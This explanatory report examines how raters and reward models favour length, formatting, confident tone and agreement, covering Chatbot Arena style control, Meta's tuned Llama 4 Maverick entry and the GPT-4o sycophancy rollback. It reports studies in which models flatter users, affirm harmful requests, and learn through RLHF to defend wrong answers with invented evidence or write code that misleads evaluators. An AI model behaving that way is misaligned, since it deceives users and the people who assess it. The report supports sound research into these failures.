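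The method also requires naming the cue in advance. Another reward model, OffsetBias, is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to remove several known biases, but formatting was not among them. On the matched pairs, the preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Finding cues that nobody has named

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, identify cues from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each pair of answers, they convert both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent content and style, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few features in a fixed set, here about 4 of 32.

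To name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the results match the feature's values better than chance. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

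The method uses the votes only in its last step, so a developer can also use it to check what a dataset can measure before paying for any labels. For example, if both answers in every pair use lists, no number of votes will show whether raters like lists.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing in prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points. How strong these preferences are varies by dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures a given set of traits, scores the preference for bold and italics at 0.17 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.08 in arena votes and 0.01 in PRISM, where annotators discussed contentious topics.

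Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model is trained on contradictory votes with no indication of where each applies.

Raters within one dataset disagree too. Community Alignment's annotators differed more in their preference for lists over paragraphs than in their preference for any other feature, and the team estimates that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's votes would steer the policy towards lists for these people as well. Neither preference is a mistake, and making the reward neutral between lists and paragraphs wouldn't suit either group.

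The method also found a cue that few developers would have thought to list. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic probably doesn't explain the gap. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. For instance, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting and thrift shops. The votes were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to score answers lower for stressing sustainability even where it matters.

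On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. They also matched 60% of the reasons annotators had written for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method, uses a language model to propose principles from individual pairs. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, 28 of its top 50 principles significantly predicted votes, compared with 43 of 50 for their own method. Inverse Constitutional AI also did not find the preference for formatting on Chatbot Arena.

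These results are correlations. Formatted answers on Chatbot Arena might win partly because stronger models use more formatting, and controlling for length doesn't rule that out. A reward model can learn the association either way, so the list is useful as a warning. Developers need matched pairs to find out whether a cue causes the preference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses altered answers to identify six likely reward-hacking mechanisms, then fine-tunes reward models on data built to counter them. All three reward models tested improved on two benchmarks of such biases and largely kept their general accuracy.

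Movva and colleagues tried a more direct repair. The strongest feature on Chatbot Arena was a preference against refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. They reversed the labels of only 1,000 pairs, those in which this feature was strongest, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, rose from 9% to 46% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant loss elsewhere.

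However, the test has surface cues of its own. *UNMASK* (2026) used an automated search to look for shortcuts in RewardBench 2 and found that an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the right answer in the safety questions. A reward model that had learned only to score apologies highly could therefore do well on those questions.

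## Public votes on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

The human votes in Zhang and colleagues' study came from Chatbot Arena, a site for ranking models that LMSYS, an academic research group, opened in 2023 and that is now called Arena. A high rank brings a developer a lot of attention, so developers have a reason to please voters even if they never train on the votes. The leaderboard score takes the place of the reward, and developers optimise for it when they decide how to tune a model and which version to enter.

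### From votes to a rank

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. It gives each language model one score for all its answers, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

Fitting these strengths is a logistic regression problem, as is training a reward model. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents links them.

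The site rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. One model ranks above another only if the gap between them exceeds the statistical uncertainty, so several models often share a rank.

A model's score reflects everything that made voters choose it. If two models are equally accurate, the one whose style voters prefer gets the higher score.

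### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus. Many users thought the Claude models were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether style explained the ranking by adding four differences between the two answers to the regression: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A's answer wins becomes

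$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry formula, the $\beta$s are the models' strengths, the $z$s are the four style differences and each $\gamma$ is the effect of one difference on the votes. The regression estimates all the strengths and effects together. It can separate them because the same two models meet many times, and the longer answer sometimes comes from one and sometimes from the other. If models win more often on the occasions when they write more, the coefficient for length goes up. Each $\beta$ then estimates how strong a model would be if both answers had the same style.

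For a feature $f$, such as length, the style difference is

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS doesn't define the outer "normalise" step. It most likely means dividing by the standard deviation across all pairs, since LMSYS says it normalises to make the coefficients comparable.

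The length coefficient in the site's 2025 update was 0.238. If two equally strong models write answers that differ only in length, by one normalised unit, the longer answer wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.238})$, or about 56%. A two-unit difference gives 62%. One unit isn't a fixed number of tokens. If the standard deviation were about a third, for example, one unit would mean that one answer was twice as long as the other.

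On the Elo scale, one unit of length is worth about 41 points. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. Style control attributes 41 of those points to length. The remaining 29 points correspond to a win rate of 54%.

In the 2024 regression, length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists therefore arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

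Movva and colleagues found a much larger effect of formatting on the same site, but they used different units and their regression had no term for each model's strength.

This table gives the overall ranks of some of the models before and after LMSYS controlled for style.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
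| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, as the sceptical users would have predicted. They moved in the same directions on prompts the site classed as hard, where GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. The rankings also depended on which features LMSYS controlled for. Controlling only for formatting raised Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling only for length raised it two.

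### Tone, emojis and a second platform

Style control corrects only for the features in the regression, so anything else voters like, such as a cheerful tone, still counts towards a model's strength. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the controls for the same leaderboard. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sort each model's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, while ignoring the user's messages.

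Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these raw win rates don't control for model or length. The regression does, and its coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. If the features are on similar scales, tone matters far less than length, and much of the raw advantage came from the models that wrote cheerful answers or from other features of their style. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004), which is consistent with the tiny difference that Zhang and colleagues found in human votes.

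Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these are mostly replies to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. Tone is part of the content in such replies, so no general correction for tone can be right for both these requests and ordinary ones.

After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a more subdued style, rose.

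A preference for longer and more formatted answers also appeared on a platform with a different design. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collects votes inside a chat application for verified users, most of whom have a college degree. From time to time the application shows a user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. (The two figures don't add up to 100% because users can also rate the answers as equally good or bad.)

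Scale AI controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time. When the regression included all three, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, mainly because both write long answers. GPT-5 Chat moved up from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

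Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, and they may sometimes be right. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering are slower, and they beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Correcting for loading time therefore removes some of the credit for those better answers, along with any credit for the wait itself.

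### Meta's experimental Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a mid-sized model with open weights, on 5 April 2025. In the launch announcement, copied on independent researcher Simon Willison's blog, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised an Elo score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in the fine print of Meta's own materials that this version was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the model Meta had released.

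The site, by then called LMArena, responded two days after the launch that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the public version and update its policies.

A year earlier, LMSYS (2024) had published rules limiting the public leaderboard to models that other people could download, reach through an API or use as a service. The experimental Maverick doesn't seem to have met that condition, though The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the rules.

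The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in the released battles, the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when style control was switched on. The public version entered the ranking without style control soon afterwards and stood 32nd on 12 April.

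The measured style features can't account for most of the gap between the two versions. Removing their estimated effect lowered the experimental version by three places, while the public version ranked thirty places below it. Ranks are a crude measure, since many models had nearly the same score, but a difference this large needs another explanation. The experimental version may have had a likeable tone, which the style control didn't cover at the time. It may also have been better at conversation in ways that users would still value after careful reading.

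The public version ranked low on LMArena but scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the combined index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which doesn't use votes. This suggests that it lost votes because of its plainer style or weaker conversation, not because it was a weak model in general.

Meta presented the entry as an ordinary experiment. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets, and attributed users' reports of mixed quality to early problems with running the model. But when Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, left the company, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's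 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

None of these statements explains how Meta tuned the model. It could have trained against a reward model built from Arena votes, fine-tuned on chatty examples or picked the most popular of several candidates. A special system prompt could also account for part of the style. Any of these methods could produce long, cheerful answers, so the released battles can't show which one Meta used. They also can't show whether the tuning made the answers less accurate, as it must have for this to be reward hacking in the strict sense.

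### Picking the best of 27

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models in the month before the Llama 4 launch, compared with ten from Google over the whole period. The site let developers test such variants under code names and didn't require them to publish every score. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so it isn't known whether the experimental Maverick scored highest of the 27. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

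Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. If 27 copies of one model each received 3,000 votes, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 Elo points, and the highest would be about 13 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

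The main dispute was about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

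The two estimates seem to measure different things. Luck alone would produce a gain close to LMArena's 11 points, but the simulated variants also differed in how much voters liked them. LMArena is right that new votes remove the gain from luck, since luck in earlier votes doesn't carry over, but they don't remove a real difference in popularity. LMArena regards this as a benefit because testing helps developers find their best models. However, the most popular of 27 variants may be the one with the most headings and the friendliest tone. A developer can therefore raise its score through style without training on any votes, and the same public will keep preferring that variant in new votes.

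In its first reply, the site stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company that can test dozens of models and hide the losing scores has a strong incentive to game the system.

LMArena also denied favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January.

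Developers can also learn voters' tastes from the battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models took part in about a fifth of the battles counted, as did Google's, which gave both companies a large supply of real prompts. To measure how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would react. Scale AI doesn't give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, and it withholds similar data for 60 days.

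### Bias or legitimate preference

Both critics and defenders of the leaderboard accept that style affects votes. They disagree about whether a ranking should count it.

Surge AI argues that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. The company sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. In one of its examples, the winning answer invents a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Voters who chose at random would do about as well, so if the sample were typical, the votes would contain almost no information about quality. That is hard to believe, because the leaderboard ranks stronger models well ahead of weak ones. Surge AI may have picked difficult cases or counted ties as disagreements.

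LMArena describes tone and formatting as components of human preference, alongside helpfulness. This is often reasonable. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a person who is upset may want a warm reply more than a complete one. It is less reasonable when nobody would defend the style on reflection. Surge AI describes how someone asked the experimental Maverick for the time and it responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. Voters on a free website also have little reason to mind a long answer, since most don't need to use it.

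A regression on votes can't settle the dispute, in part because length and formatting correlate with things it doesn't measure. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be correct. The regression attributes some of the benefit of correctness to length, so the adjusted ranking penalises a model for reasoning that voters were right to reward.

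An experiment could fix this problem by varying the length at random while keeping the content the same, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. But even a perfect estimate of the effect wouldn't show why longer answers win. If extra length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, voters may have read the added explanation and found it useful, or they may have skimmed both answers and assumed that the longer one was more thorough. Both cases would produce the same coefficient of 0.238, so telling them apart would require evidence beyond the vote, such as whether voters change their minds after checking the facts.

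The right ranking also depends on its purpose. A company that will specify the length of the model's answers has little use for a score that rewards length, so the style-controlled ranking suits it better. The unadjusted ranking is more useful to someone who wants to know which chatbot people will enjoy with its default settings. Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn to favour length unless the developer also applies the adjustment in training.

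### How Arena handles style now

Arena still uses style control, though not everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected answers based on web search differently from ordinary chat, and it switched the search leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry scores by default. The style-controlled text ranking was still in use in 2026, when a user named andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the published data, and a maintainer added it.

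In May 2026 Arena extended the regression to two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles, in which voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The method is the same as for length, but correcting for the left-hand bias is less controversial because an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

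Companies can still test unreleased variants under code names, which Arena says lets the public influence which models move forward. Since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough votes after its release. Arena's April 2026 policy addresses what Meta did by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

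Some of Arena's newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals from people's work with AI agents, such as whether they download the resulting files and how often they have to correct the agent. Long or cheerful answers probably help an agent less on these measures, although users may be slower to correct an agent that sounds confident.

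## Agreeable and confident tone: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and then, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Unlike Meta, which never explained how it tuned the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI described what had changed in its reward.

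### What changed and who noticed

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

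An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.37. If their share rises to 40% and both signals stay the same, the candid answer trails by 0.02. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy writes the candid answer 40 times as often as the flattering one at the 10% weight, but slightly less often at the 40% weight. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or said how much each change contributed.

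A thumbs rating judges a single answer, so unlike a pairwise comparison it has no rejected answer, and the data come only from users who choose to click. The case is still relevant to comparisons because both methods reward whatever pleases a person making a quick judgement. OpenAI also used comparisons to check the update before launch. In A/B tests, it gave the new model to a small number of users and measured side-by-side preferences, thumbs ratings and usage. These users seemed to like the new model.

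OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results, and it decided to launch the update.

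OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Most of the changes OpenAI then promised concern the decision to launch. It would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Its promises about training were vaguer. It would steer the model away from sycophancy and give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback. That last promise addresses the rater's part in the failure, since a person may enjoy flattering advice at first but regret it later.

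### Agreement and confidence in older preference data

Agreement and confidence, like length, are easier to notice than errors. Two studies measured their effect on raters in 2023, using models that are now outdated.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen votes, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

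No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. Training can amplify a small edge like this, as it does with length.

The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the reward model's preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and were less informative. Corrections that explained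 the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so well-written falsehoods probably caused most of their mistakes, rather than a wish to hear their own views confirmed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more votes from non-experts may not eliminate sycophancy.

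Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy was already present when that stage began. When the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds they measured declined. The reward model also favoured sycophancy less when the team inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation being scored, so it had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

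A confident tone, by contrast, hides errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers, told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. This table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

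| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The 300 answers also covered two other styles, simple and complex language, so there were at most about 60 per style. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore fewer than ten answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. The crowd workers' low figure for authoritative answers is more reliable because it comes from about 300 answers.

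Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence or that they perceive good answers as more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality rating. They call this second finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

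### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If raters miss errors in confident answers, RLHF could teach a model to hide its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with people as the final judges. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

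The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Only the Arena reward came from ordinary chatbot comparisons.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF |
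|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the team trained directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people much less.

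The time limits matter because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and finishing one in three minutes would mean reading well over 1,000 words a minute. Wen and colleagues note that they tested only two kinds of task and one level of evaluator skill, and asked only whether an answer was correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the passage's opening, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. The policy learned to be persuasive because it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they gave the policy and reward models the full passage and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, training against the Arena reward raised accuracy from 49%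 to 72%. When they used Llama 3.1 with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still disappeared.

This greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human evaluation, and their criticism doesn't overturn its result. The reward model couldn't check the answers, so training favoured ones that sounded right, and these also fooled the human evaluators, who did have the passage. Reward models used in practice can also be unable to check an answer, for example when a user gives only one side of a quarrel. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt how much effect it has when the feedback comes from annotators instead of a product's users.

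### Newer votes and newer models

Agreeing with a user who is right is correct, but Sharma and colleagues' regression couldn't separate it from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address this by having a language model label both the user's claim and how far each answer agrees with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

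| User's claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreeable answers is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference also comes from cases where agreeing was right. Arena voters are the clear exception, since they often favoured the more agreeable answer when a user's moral or personal claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may simply pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about values.

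Even when voters have good reasons for their choices, their votes can mislead a reward model about agreement, as they can about length. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model on the votes to test it.

They did find that an AI judge's instructions can produce sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded agreement. The rule for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model on rules that promoted either the value or its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rules promoted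 the value and in 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 models, adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so high rates are not inevitable.

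Models also often agree with people who ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of the paper's examples, described by The Decoder, a user asks whether it was wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

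### Whether users want it

People tend to rate such answers highly. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

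When people can try several styles, the preference is less one-sided. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

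Making a model more sycophantic may bring no benefit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini unchanged and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the unchanged one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on an email.

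Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the unchanged version and the two sycophantic ones, but with only about 50 people per version in each task, they could have missed a modest difference. It's also unclear from the ratings whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the objective version was no less useful for that task despite its lower ratings.

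### Why tone is harder to handle than length

Some of this preference is reasonable. A grieving person may want comfort before advice, and a beginner may keep writing because someone praised a first draft. A fair test is whether people would still want the tone if they knew everything the model could have told them. The participants who chose a model because it was easy to talk to might well still want its tone, but someone who skipped an apology because a chatbot had taken their side probably would not.

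In principle, a developer could keep the warmth and remove the false agreement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic answers changed people's minds in both a human-like and a machine-like style, so friendly wording was not the cause. But warmth and false agreement are hard to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points in five models trained to sound warmer. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

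Measuring tone is also harder than counting tokens. Arena's sentiment labels capture how cheerful an answer is, but an answer can be cheerful and still be right, or confirm a delusion in a sober tone. Raters can tell whether agreement is sycophantic only if they know whether the user is right, and raters who knew that would have been harder to fool. Even simple labels are unreliable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated user messages, each using an assigned tactic such as flattery or emotional pressure. In a sample of these messages, two AI judges both identified the assigned tactic as the main one only 23% of the time.

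Matched pairs are difficult to build for the same reason. Removing "probably" changes the claim, whereas removing bold text leaves the wording intact. Making the reward neutral towards confidence, as Chen and colleagues' two-part reward does for length, would not help either. A model's confidence should match how likely it is to be right, so the reward for confidence has to depend on accuracy. Ordinary reward models tend to penalise hedging instead, and penalising length can make a model sound even more confident.

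## An AI judge and its length correction: AlpacaEval

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use AI judges instead. These judges rank finished models on benchmarks and label much of the preference data used to train new ones. A judge's preference for long or heavily formatted answers can therefore raise a model's benchmark score and influence how new models write.

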